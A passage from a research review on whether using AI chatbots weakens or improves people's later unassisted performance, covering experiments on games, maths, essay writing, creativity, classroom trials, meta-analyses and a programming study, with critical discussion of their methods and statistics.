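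*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger contrary result from Othello, a strategy game in which players compete to hold the most discs on a 64-square board. In the experiment, 111 people played the end of a game with GPT-5.5 and 100 people played it alone. Both groups then played two more endgames without help. The AI group finished the first game with 27.3 discs on average and the control group with 21.5.

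In the later games, the AI group was ahead by a negligible 0.25 discs (d = 0.08), with a 95% interval from 0.58 discs worse to 1.09 better. Since 0.58 discs is about 0.2 SD, the result is hard to reconcile with a harm much larger than the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. However, former AI users rated their own success in the later games higher than the control group rated theirs.

The results may differ from those of the fraction experiments because a single endgame probably teaches a beginner very little, so the AI had little learning to displace. The study's design may also have contributed. Li and colleagues selected people who could write a good prompt, required them to send the assistant at least five messages, and told the assistant to act as a coach, though it would give the best move on request.

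How players talked to the assistant was again correlated with how they did later. Players who often explained their own reasoning did better in the unaided games (a correlation of 0.36). Players who often asked for the move did better while they had the AI (0.38) but worse in the unaided games (−0.22). Li and colleagues found that explaining one's reasoning was unrelated to their brief measures of skill from before players had the AI, but they did not assign anyone to explain their reasoning. People who like thinking about the board may simply do more of it both with and without the AI.

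*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm in a randomised experiment with a follow-up immediately after the AI was removed. Less-educated participants kept a modest part of their gain. The follow-up did not set a new task requiring the same skills, so the paper calls this "carry over" rather than learning.

### Explanations as practice material

AI can also improve later scores when it explains a problem. In *Math Education With Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), adults practised high-school maths and then took an unassisted test on new problems. An early version of the study had 1,200 participants. Some saw only the correct answer to each practice problem, some also saw a standard GPT-4 explanation, and some saw an explanation from GPT-4 instructed to act like a human tutor. The experiment also varied whether people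 had to try the problem before or after seeing this material.

People who saw explanations did better on the test than people who saw only answers, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried the problem first. In a talk about the study, co-author Jake Hofman described a problem for which the standard GPT-4 offered a correct but obscure formula, while the tutor version suggested picking a value for an unspecified number to make the problem easier. There were signs that the tutor version helped slightly more.

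In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues showed some people explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These people learned less than those who saw correct explanations but more than those who saw only correct answers. A sound method may still help people learn when the arithmetic is wrong, though this depends on the kind of mistake the AI makes.

These results don't contradict Liu and colleagues'. Participants in the try-first groups got the AI's help only after making an attempt, so they could not use it to avoid the work. Kumar and colleagues also compared explanations with bare answers, while Liu and colleagues compared a chatbot with working alone and seeing the solution after a mistake. The Decoder's *From AI to A+* notes that the first version of Kumar and colleagues' study had no group with ordinary textbook explanations, so the benefit may come from having any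 decent explanation.

### Effort, skill and later tests

A later test would help to separate low effort from missing skill, because annoyance at losing the AI should be gone by the next day, but people still won't know a method they never learned.

Paying people for correct answers can also help. When Wu and colleagues did this, the group with cheap AI help was about as accurate as the others in the last phase but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. This suggests that when people have a reason to try, at least some of the harm may be slower work instead of wrong answers.

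In the few studies with delayed tests, differences present at the end of practice have tended to last, whether AI had harmed or helped. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT (2026)* tested 55 students on their memory of code they had just submitted. Those who had worked without AI scored 53% and those who had used it scored 41%, and the gap was unchanged 48 hours later. On a simpler measure, whether students could accurately recall a line of their code, the gap narrowed, with the score falling from 85% to 65% for those without AI and from 48% to 45% for those with it. These results measure memory of one's own code, which is different from the ability to program.

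Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a chess-training study that comes closer to testing skill. Players could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, and many did so in difficult positions even though they knew it hurt their learning. The resulting deficit still showed up in tests several weeks after training ended.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI (2026)* found that one study session without AI raised students' test scores by 1.02 SD, and that access to AI added about a quarter of that. A smaller gain from AI remained a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so cheating may have inflated the immediate gain.

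Rani and colleagues (2026), whose study Trattner summarises, followed people for four weeks as they discussed the accuracy of claims with an AI. Participants became less accurate from week to week at judging new claims immediately after using the AI. But no group went without AI for the same period, so the decline could have come from boredom with the study.

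## Experiments on writing and generating ideas

Writing is harder to score than fractions or logic puzzles, which have right answers, so the findings depend more on what researchers choose to measure. They can grade the text, check how well the writer remembers it, or ask the writer to produce something new without help. Only the last tests writing skill. The most famous study of AI and writing is mainly about memory and brain activity, though people often cite it as proof that ChatGPT erodes ability.

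### The MIT essay study

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays while wearing EEG caps, which record electrical activity from the scalp. Each person kept to one condition for three essays, and 18 of them returned for a fourth session in which they swapped conditions. The study took four months.

| Group | Sessions 1–3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|
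| ChatGPT | 18 people write with ChatGPT | 9 of them write with no tools |
| Search engine | 18 people write with a search engine | none |
| No tools | 18 people write unaided | 9 of them write with ChatGPT |

In the first three sessions, Kosmyna and colleagues found the strongest and most widespread brain connectivity in the group with no tools and the weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

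In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users had reduced connectivity in two frequency bands while writing without assistance, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as "under-engagement". They called the overall effect "cognitive debt" because, as with borrowing money, the writer benefits now, by saving effort, but is worse off later.

The memory result is the most convincing part of the study but also the least surprising. People remember words they came up with themselves better than words they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. Kosmyna told Time that the ChatGPT users "basically didn't integrate any of it" into their memory networks. That could well be true of an essay that ChatGPT largely wrote, but it would be little evidence of whether they could write one themselves. Similarly, someone who reports little ownership of such an essay may be accurately describing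 who wrote it.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, give two more reasons to doubt quoting as a measure. AI-written sentences may be more complex and so harder to recite, and understanding an argument matters more than reciting a line of it. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the results.

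### What EEG connectivity measures

Electrodes on the scalp detect tiny voltage changes that occur when many brain cells act in sync. Researchers separate the signal into frequency bands, including theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (13 to 30). To estimate connectivity, they calculate how closely the signals at two electrodes are related and which one seems to influence the other. These estimates describe statistical relationships between recordings and don't show what someone is thinking or how well they are thinking.

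Kosmyna and colleagues relied heavily on counts of "significant connections". Stanković and colleagues point out that a connection counted as significant if it was reliably stronger in one group than in another, so the counts don't measure a connection's absolute strength. Suppose the link between two electrodes averages 0.30 in one group and 0.28 in the other, and the difference is statistically reliable. The first group gets one significant connection and the second gets none, even though their links are almost equally strong.

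The results were also more mixed than the headline suggests. By the same counting method, the ChatGPT group had more connections in the beta band than the group with no tools, and in some bands it also had stronger connectivity than the search-engine group.

Even a large and consistent drop in connectivity would not show that anyone had lost an ability, because putting in less effort with help doesn't show how well a person can do without it. The groups were also doing different tasks, since people with ChatGPT spend part of their time writing requests and reading replies, while people without it have to plan and compose every sentence. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or low motivation.

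It's also unclear whether more brain activity on an EEG means more learning. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that we don't know which kinds of brain activity matter for learning.

Other measures of effort have the same limitation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* is the protocol for a randomised trial designed to track college students' eye movements and pupil size while they write with or without ChatGPT. The trial should show whether students put in less effort with ChatGPT, but its stated objectives do not include measuring how well they write without it afterwards.

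### The fourth session

Only one session of the MIT study, in which the groups swapped conditions, resembles a withdrawal test, and it is a weak one. The ChatGPT group had used ChatGPT from the start, so the study has no baseline of their unaided writing and cannot show that their skills declined.

The comparison was also uneven because the people with no tools had already written without help three times when the former ChatGPT users first did so. Some of the difference in brain activity could come from getting used to writing an essay unaided, with a cap on, in a laboratory. Participants also returned to a topic they had already written about, which could have changed their results. Stanković and colleagues suggest adding groups that keep the same tool while writing on a familiar topic. If people who kept using ChatGPT showed the same drop in connectivity, taking it away could not be the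 cause.

With nine people in each group, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.4 standard deviations or more, which is very large. Small studies sometimes produce significant results anyway, but the effects they report are then likely to be exaggerated.

Kosmyna and colleagues' paper contradicts itself about memory in the fourth session. According to Stanković and colleagues, the results section reports that people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just started using it, but the discussion section reports the opposite. Until someone resolves this, the session is poor evidence about memory in either direction.

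### Sample size and statistics

Stanković and colleagues calculate that the main comparisons needed about 159 people, almost three times the 54 who took part. That figure assumes a medium-sized effect and a 95% chance of detecting it. With the more usual 80% chance, the same calculation gives about 100 people. With 54 people, the chance of detecting such an effect was only around 50%, even assuming everyone came to all four sessions. Some comparisons of essays on a single topic used only two to four essays per group.

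The number of tests is probably a bigger problem. The researchers seem to have tested pairs of electrodes separately, with a limit of 1,000 tests. Even if there were no real differences, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 significant results. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but they don't explain which tests that covers or how strict the correction was. Nobody outside the team can tell how many of the connections would remain significant after a proper correction.

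The paper also has smaller discrepancies. It reports that 55 people completed the experiments but analyses 54, without explaining why it left one out. One figure includes a group that switched from no tools to a search engine, but the study's design has no such group. The discussion describes the no-tools group as more satisfied with their essays, but that group was the least satisfied after the first session and stayed less satisfied than the search-engine group throughout. Such errors are easy to make in a 206-page preprint and don't show that the main findings are false, but they make it hard to rely on any single number.

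### Does "cognitive debt" fit the evidence?

If using ChatGPT builds up a debt, that debt should grow with use. Researchers could test this by taking ChatGPT away from some people after one essay, from others after three, and from others after ten, and checking whether those who had used it longer did worse. Kosmyna and colleagues took it away only once, after three essays. Participants also had less exposure than the study's four months suggest, since the experiment controlled how they wrote only a few times in that period.

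The search-engine group's results also fit the idea poorly. These participants relied on a tool but were no worse at quoting their essays than people who had none (p = 1). A sample this small can't rule out a modest difference, but the pattern suggests that memory suffered from having the sentences written for you, not from merely getting help from a computer.

Stanković and colleagues think the results reflect differences in attention more than in the ability to learn, and they find no strong evidence that using ChatGPT made people perform worse. They praise the study's ambition and dataset, and most of their criticisms read as advice for a revision. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, scientists also warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

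Turner (2026) still repeats the strong reading in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, citing the study as showing "worse performance when the tool was removed". The reduced connectivity in session 4 doesn't establish that, and the recall results from that session contradict each other. There does not yet seem to be a published replication or a formal reply from Kosmyna and colleagues that would settle the matter.

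### Writing the next piece without AI

A better way to test whether AI affects writing skill is to have people use it and then write something else without it. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the logic-puzzle experiment, did this with workplace tasks such as writing a performance review for a subordinate. According to Fortune (2025), some people used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both tasks alone.

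The advantage that people had with ChatGPT disappeared on the second task, when they no longer had its help. This does not show that they lost skill, since only a score below the control group's would suggest harm.

Motivation did fall. Wu and colleagues concluded that people felt disconnected from their work when they did not fully control what they produced, and that this feeling carried over to the next task. That could matter a lot in a job where people switch between AI-assisted and unaided work all day, because someone bored by unaided work may do less of it and so get less practice.

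However, as in the first fractions experiment, only the AI group had to adjust to losing a tool, which could explain part of the dip. A dip that wears off within an hour would pose little risk to skill. But if it returns every time people stop using the chatbot, they could end up avoiding the work that keeps them in practice.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that giving people a passive role in early creative work could lower their satisfaction and the quality of the result, and that these effects might be greater for writers who were better to begin with. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation. But the paper concerns work done with AI, so it can't show whether writers who plan their own pieces write better when they no longer have AI.

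Riva and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 117 university students wrote essays under different conditions. ChatGPT improved the essays, but students who had used it did not differ significantly from the others in how much they learned about the subject or how well they could apply it elsewhere. The researchers who ran the experiment called this "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students stopped planning and checking their own work.

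That result doesn't fully support the name. The experiment had four groups of about 30 people, so it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 SD or more, and could easily have missed a moderate harm or benefit. It also measured knowledge of the subject, and a student can learn a lot about a subject without becoming a better writer, or the reverse.

Longer studies should be better at detecting changes in skill. Contractor and Reyes's trial with university students included essays written without AI. A three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers ended with a task done without AI. Earlier AI use helped senior lawyers on that task but, on average, did not help juniors.

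### Creativity after AI help

AI usually helps people produce more creative work while they are using it. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 141 effects from 44 studies, found that people working with AI did significantly better overall than people working alone. All of these comparisons measured AI users' performance while they had its help.

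In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025), Harsh Kumar, who also led the study of maths explanations, and colleagues tested how people perform after using AI. Their two experiments, with 1,100 people in total, covered divergent and convergent thinking. In divergent thinking, people come up with many possibilities, such as unusual uses for an everyday object. In convergent thinking, they look for a single answer, such as one word that connects three others. Some people had an AI that gave them answers, some had one that coached them, and a control group had neither. Everyone then did a final round without AI.

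The AI helped while people had it, but it did not make them more creative afterwards, and the results suggest it may have made them somewhat less so. Coaching doesn't seem to have reliably solved the problem, so hints may not always be safe. People may have missed practice or become stuck on the kinds of ideas the AI had shown them.

### Do ideas stay alike?

AI can improve each person's ideas while making the group's ideas less varied. Suppose ten students each propose a way for their canteen to waste less food. With AI, each proposal might be better than what the student would have written alone, but seven of the ten might be some version of an app, a similarity that a judge reading one proposal at a time would miss.

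Riva and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-generated ideas made individual short stories more creative but also more similar to one another. In another experiment they describe, rewarding writers for originality led them to copy fewer AI suggestions word for word and produce more varied texts, though these were still less varied than texts written without AI.

Those results come from people who still had the tool. Qinghan Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT Is Gone*, followed 61 college students for longer. One group used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days while the other worked alone, and both then worked without it on days 7 and 30. The ChatGPT group was more creative throughout the five days but fell back to its starting level without the tool. The ideas from that group remained more alike even after the students stopped using ChatGPT.

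The return to baseline in the first result means that nothing was lost, so it isn't atrophy. The second result is closer to mis-skilling because the students may have picked up ChatGPT's habits, though a common idea isn't necessarily a wrong one. Individual students also couldn't detect such a harm in their own work.

The evidence that ChatGPT changed how the students come up with ideas is limited. The researchers analysed 3,302 ideas from only 61 people, and ideas from the same person tend to resemble each other. The students may also have reused suggestions they remembered from the first week. A follow-up using an unrelated kind of problem, where remembered suggestions wouldn't help, could show whether their way of coming up with ideas had changed.

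## Trials with school and university students

Classroom trials usually last longer than laboratory experiments, and the results often count towards students' grades. The best-known study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), tested two versions of GPT-4 in a trial of nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. PNAS published the results in 2025.

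### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions over one semester, covering roughly 15% of their maths course. In each session, the teacher went over a topic the class had already studied, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

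The groups differed only in what they had during practice. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a scaffolded tutor, which gave hints but not full solutions. The researchers assigned whole classes to the groups, but the school fills its ordinary classes at random, so the students should have been similar across groups.

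| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Scaffolded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% below the control group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

The 17% figure makes the gap sound larger than it is because the average score was so low. The gap was 5.4 points out of 100, or 0.19 SD, almost the same as in Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment. The result for the tutor is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from about 0.11 SD worse than the control group to 0.08 SD better. So the tutor probably did little harm, but students who more than doubled their practice scores with it don't seem to have learned anything extra.

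The trial avoids some problems of the online experiments. Both the practice and the exam counted towards final grades, so students had a reason to try, and after the first session they should have expected to lose the laptop. The researchers did not test students at the start of each session, but skills hardly fade in 90 minutes, so the lower exam scores are a case of never-skilling.

### What the tutor did differently

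Both tools ran on GPT-4 and looked identical to students. They differed in their hidden instructions, which appear in full in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The plain chatbot's instructions contained little more than the problem and a request to help the student and follow her instructions carefully.

The tutor's instructions were much longer. It had to ask students to show their work and explain where they were stuck before it gave any help. It then had to start with as little information as possible and add more if they still struggled. It was not allowed to give the full solution, even if a student told it to play a role or ignore its instructions. Teachers at the school also supplied the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and advice on how to respond to them.

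One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The tutor was to begin by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she said that the slope was 2, the number in front of x, the tutor would warn her that the equation isn't in the form that shows the slope, which is 2/3. If she got as far as 2x − 3y + c = 0, the tutor would confirm this and leave her to work out that c is 13.

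The tutor therefore had two advantages over the plain chatbot. It withheld answers from students, and it had the correct answers itself. Having the correct answers mattered a lot with GPT-4. When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time.

These errors seem to explain most of the difference in practice scores between the two tools. For problems that GPT-4 always got right, the researchers' estimates imply that the plain chatbot raised scores by 36 points and the tutor by 34. Much of the 127% gain therefore came from the teachers' answer key, so it isn't good evidence that hints are a better way to teach.

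The chatbot's errors could also have caused the poor exam results by teaching students wrong methods, which would be mis-skilling. But students with the chatbot did not do reliably worse on exam problems if GPT-4 had tended to use faulty logic on the matching practice problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly copied answers and so missed the practice. Their messages to the AI support this, since students with the plain chatbot usually just asked for the answer, while those with the tutor increasingly tried the problem or asked for help.

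Copying is probably the main explanation, but the evidence doesn't rule out some effect from GPT-4's errors. Weak evidence suggests that arithmetic mistakes carried over to the exam. For problems GPT-4 always got right, the estimated harm was 3.5 points instead of 5.4 and was no longer statistically significant.

The students used GPT-4 in autumn 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths. A plain chatbot today would probably raise practice scores about as much as the tutor did. But students would have less reason to check its answers, so copying from better models may be no less harmful.

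### Coursework after 45 days

The Turkish students took their exam straight after practising. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a trial with a much longer delay. Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. He let half of them use ChatGPT however they liked and told the other half to use no AI.

On a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the control group 68.5%. The difference of 0.68 SD is more than three times the size of the effect in Turkey.

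The ChatGPT group had also studied much less, averaging 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 1.1 points to 0.65 on a ten-point scale but remained significant. He concludes that shorter study time explains only part of the harm from ChatGPT. He may be right, but students chose how long to study, so the adjustment in effect compares ChatGPT users who studied unusually long with non-users who studied unusually little. These may be quite different kinds of students.

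There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test, although similar numbers dropped out of each group. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered the whole set, so it's unclear how much of a student's score reflected her own preparation. Nobody checked whether the control group had avoided AI, though secret use would probably have made any harm look smaller rather than larger.

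Barcaui also argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. The study can't show this because it had no test at the end of the two weeks. Barcaui's forgetting curves are based on the assumption that everyone began at 100%, but the ChatGPT group may instead have learned less.

### A trial in which AI helped

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes report the opposite result for 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had a short introductory text and could search the web. Half could also use AI, and about two-thirds of that group used the ChatGPT account provided.

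All the students then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, 205 of them returned for a ten-question test and a second essay on the same topic, again without help. Contractor and Reyes had not told them to expect more tests.

| Outcome | AI available? | Effect of access to AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay | Yes | +0.34 SD | 0.024 |
| First test | No | +0.28 SD | 0.021 |
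| Test a week later | No | +0.21 SD | 0.068 |
| Essay a week later | No | +0.24 SD | 0.083 |

The first essay measures assisted performance, and a detector flagged much more of the AI group's text as machine-written. The second essay is more informative. Graders who didn't know the students' groups still preferred the AI group's essays, mainly for their use of evidence and their style. This suggests that these students remembered more to write about, although neither delayed result is significant at the usual 5% level.

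The immediate gain is more doubtful because of cheating. On the first test, about 4% of the control group and roughly 17% of the AI group broke the rules, by their own account or a supervisor's. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for only 1.2 to 1.6 points of the 7.2-percentage-point gain from AI access. But when they left out everyone who admitted cheating, the effect fell from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD, which a study of this size can't distinguish from zero. Nobody seems to have cheated in the second session, so its results are better evidence that AI helped.

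### Tutoring and delegation in one model

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model of a student who divides her effort between research (r) and writing (w). Both add to her knowledge (K), and both improve her essay (Q). With most of the model's constants set to 1, as in one of their illustrations, it says:

K = (1 + t)r + w

Q = w + K if she writes the essay, or a fixed value if AI writes it

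She chooses r and w to maximise K + Q − (r² + w²)/2

The last term is the burden of effort, which rises faster the harder she works. The value of t is the extra knowledge she gets from each unit of research when AI explains things to her.

A student who writes her own essay gains from knowledge twice, once because she values it and again because it improves the essay. She therefore maximises 2K + w minus the cost of effort, and chooses r = 2(1 + t) and w = 3. If AI writes the essay, her knowledge no longer affects its quality, so she maximises only K minus the cost of effort, and chooses r = 1 + t and w = 1. The table shows what happens if t is 0.5 when she uses AI as a tutor.

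| Use of AI | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tutoring only | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Tutoring and delegation | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Delegation only | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Tutoring makes research more rewarding, so the student does more of it and learns more from each unit. Delegation removes much of her reason to work. It also reduces the benefit of tutoring, because she does less of the research that tutoring makes more productive.

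The student may delegate her essay to AI even when AI would write a worse one. With tutoring, her own essay would have a quality of 10.5, but she would rather hand in any AI essay with a quality above about 7.4 because it saves so much effort. She is less likely to do this if she cares more about learning, or if a test will reward her for what she knows.

The effect on a whole class depends on how many students delegate. With these numbers, tutoring alone raises a student's knowledge by 2.5 points, while tutoring combined with delegation lowers it by 1.75. If all students have access to the same AI, the class average rises as long as fewer than about 59% of them delegate. The same chatbot could therefore raise the average in one class and lower it in another, even if the model is right about every student.

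The model assumes that t is positive, so it doesn't prove that AI tutoring works. The trial's data on how students spent their time offer only limited support. Students with access to AI shifted about 4% of their time, or about a minute and a half, towards reading and searching. Even if all their learning came from reading and searching, and rose in proportion to the time spent, this shift would add about 0.1 SD. If the full gain of 0.28 SD is real, most of it must have come from learning more per minute.

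### Who learned, and who thought they had

To see whether delegation mattered, a research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and grouped the users by what they had asked for. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI.

| Type of use | Students | First test | First essay, with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-seeking | 46 | +0.34 SD | +0.09 SD | +0.24 SD | +0.23 SD |
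| Both | 20 | +0.58 SD | +0.89 SD | +0.28 SD | +0.25 SD |
| Delegation | 7 | +0.29 SD | +1.50 SD | −0.24 SD | −0.14 SD |

Delegators handed in by far the best essays when they had AI, but their advantage was gone a week later. The model predicts this, but there were only seven delegators, so their result on the later test is compatible with anything from a very large harm to a moderate benefit. The classification is also uncertain, because an AI model that sorted the same conversations counted 18 delegators instead of seven.

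Students who asked ChatGPT for explanations and also had it do some of the writing did about as well later as those who only asked for explanations. With 20 people this could easily be chance, but it suggests that handing over part of a task need not be harmful if the student still engages with the material.

Students may struggle to choose well because many misjudge how much AI helps them. After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked all students how they would have done in the other group. Those who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, about 6.5 times the actual effect of 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use AI put the benefit at 3.0 points, close to the actual effect.

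The Turkish students were less realistic about AI's effects, even after using it. Those with the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the tutor wrongly thought it had significantly improved their exam performance. These misjudgments are a problem for the model, which assumes that students know how much learning they give up when they delegate.

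### What the pooled figures measure

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other randomised trials in which students either had access to AI or did not, then took a test without it. On average, access to AI raised scores on that test by 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), which would put the average student with access ahead of about 58% of the control group.

Results vary widely among the pooled trials. In Sierra Leone, 48 maths classes either used a guided version of Google's Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks or were taught as usual, and the Gemini classes finished 0.26 SD ahead. Huang and colleagues (2025) gave dental students a week of training videos with or without ChatGPT, and those with ChatGPT did 0.67 SD better in a virtual-reality test of operating skills. But among 572 students learning Esperanto, Franco and colleagues (2026) found that those with unrestricted ChatGPT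 did about as well as those without AI (a difference of 0.04 SD).

An average of such different trials is a poor guide to the effect of any particular way of using AI, and it can hide harms. Contractor and Reyes first combined the results within each study, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This turns Bastani and colleagues' two results, −0.19 SD for the plain chatbot and −0.01 SD for the tutor, into a single effect of about −0.06 SD. Contractor and Reyes also omit Barcaui's trial, which seems to meet their criteria and would have lowered the average.

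Other meta-analyses report much larger benefits. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, reviewed 69 experimental studies, mostly at universities, and reported an effect of g = 0.7 on academic performance. Yan and colleagues criticised this meta-analysis for conflating performance with learning. Doo and Park (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement*, pooled 22 publications and found effects of 0.57 overall and 0.93 for middle and high school students.

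The Turkish trial shows how much the choice of outcome matters. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 0.48 standard deviations (SD) and the tutor raised them by 1.26 SD, but neither improved exam results. A meta-analysis that used the practice scores would record two substantial benefits. Similarly, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) found that an AI coding tool improved children's work during training by 1.67 SD but made no detectable difference on a test they took without it immediately afterwards.

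Besides mixing assisted and unassisted scores, Deng and colleagues' review includes experiments that are hard to interpret. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education. An effect in search of a cause*, checked some of the review's experiments for a clear account of what students did with ChatGPT, a clear account of what the control group did, and a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority had all three. If the ChatGPT group also got better teaching materials or more time, for example, the chatbot may have had little to do with the result. Weidlich and colleagues think the pooled figure of 0.7 could be too high or too low, so it shouldn't be treated as an upper limit on what students learn from AI.

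Of these figures, 0.19 SD is the best estimate of the average effect on what students can do alone, because every trial included in it tested them without AI. The average covers only the tools and lessons that researchers chose to study.

### Why the trials disagree

The three main trials differed in several ways at once.

| | Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Barcaui | Contractor and Reyes |
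|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Maths problems | Preparing a talk | Reading and writing an essay |
| Study time | Fixed class period | Up to the student | Up to 35 minutes |
| Usual use of AI | Asking for answers | Not reported | Asking for explanations |
| Unassisted test | Same session | 45 days later | Same session and a week later |
| Effect of AI | −0.19 SD | −0.68 SD | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |

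The timing of the test probably matters least. The gain at Middlebury seemed to shrink over a week, from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9, but that difference could be due to chance. Even if the gain kept fading, it would approach zero, and there is no obvious reason it would become a large deficit by day 45. The Turkish students did worse on a test taken the same day.

The type of tool matters more, but it doesn't fully explain the differences in results. Withholding answers seems to have prevented harm in Turkey, but unrestricted ChatGPT helped students at Middlebury, and some scaffolded tutors have had no benefit. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave programming students in Munich either a scaffolded tutor or ordinary ChatGPT for a 90-minute exercise. Both groups did better on the exercise than students without AI, but neither learned more.

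How students used the tool explains more of the difference between the Turkish and Middlebury results. Most of the Turkish students with the plain chatbot asked for answers, while most AI users at Middlebury asked for explanations at least some of the time. The tasks may have encouraged this. A maths problem has one answer, which students can copy without getting the practice they need for the exam. Reading an explanation of gene editing teaches them facts that a test will cover. Trials that steer students towards one kind of use can test this more directly. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials, and four reported higher later scores when students had to do more of the thinking.

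Study time is probably the most important difference between the Middlebury and Brazilian trials. Students in the Middlebury laboratory had little else to do, and both groups worked for about 33 minutes. Barcaui's students in Brazil could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. Ordinary homework is more like the Brazilian trial. School records suggest that students do use AI to finish faster, according to FutureEd's report on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026.

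Students can learn more per hour with AI and still end up knowing less if they study much less. At Middlebury, access to AI added 0.28 SD to the 1.02 SD that students gained without it, or about 27% more learning in the same time. If learning were proportional to study time, a student with AI could study about a fifth less and learn just as much. The ChatGPT users in Brazil studied 45% less. As a rough estimate, at the Middlebury rate they would have learned about 30% less than students without AI. The true loss would probably be smaller, because students usually learn less in the last hour of study than in the first.

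## Trials with programmers, lawyers and consultants

Unlike students, people at work mostly learn while trying to get something else done. A programmer picks up a new tool because a feature is due, and a junior lawyer learns to draft patents by drafting them for clients. If AI does this work, the employer may get a good product and never notice that the employee has learned less. Several trials have had professionals, or people training for a profession, work with AI and then tested them without it. The results are mixed.

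### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who were using Trio for the first time. Trio is a library for asynchronous programming, in which a program runs other jobs while it waits for a slow one to finish. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones.

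All participants had instructions, examples and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The questions covered the ideas behind Trio, what a piece of code does, and what is wrong with faulty code. None required writing code, so syntax errors couldn't lower the scores.

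The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a research fellow. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect was d = 0.74 (p = 0.01), well above the 0.45 SD in Liu and colleagues' first fractions experiment. But with 26 people per group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the size of the harm is much less certain than its existence.

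The two groups weren't perfectly matched. On a short test of asynchronous programming before the study, six people in the control group got full marks, compared with three in the AI group, but the AI group was faster on a warm-up exercise in ordinary Python. Adjusting for warm-up time left the effect almost unchanged, at 0.73 SD.

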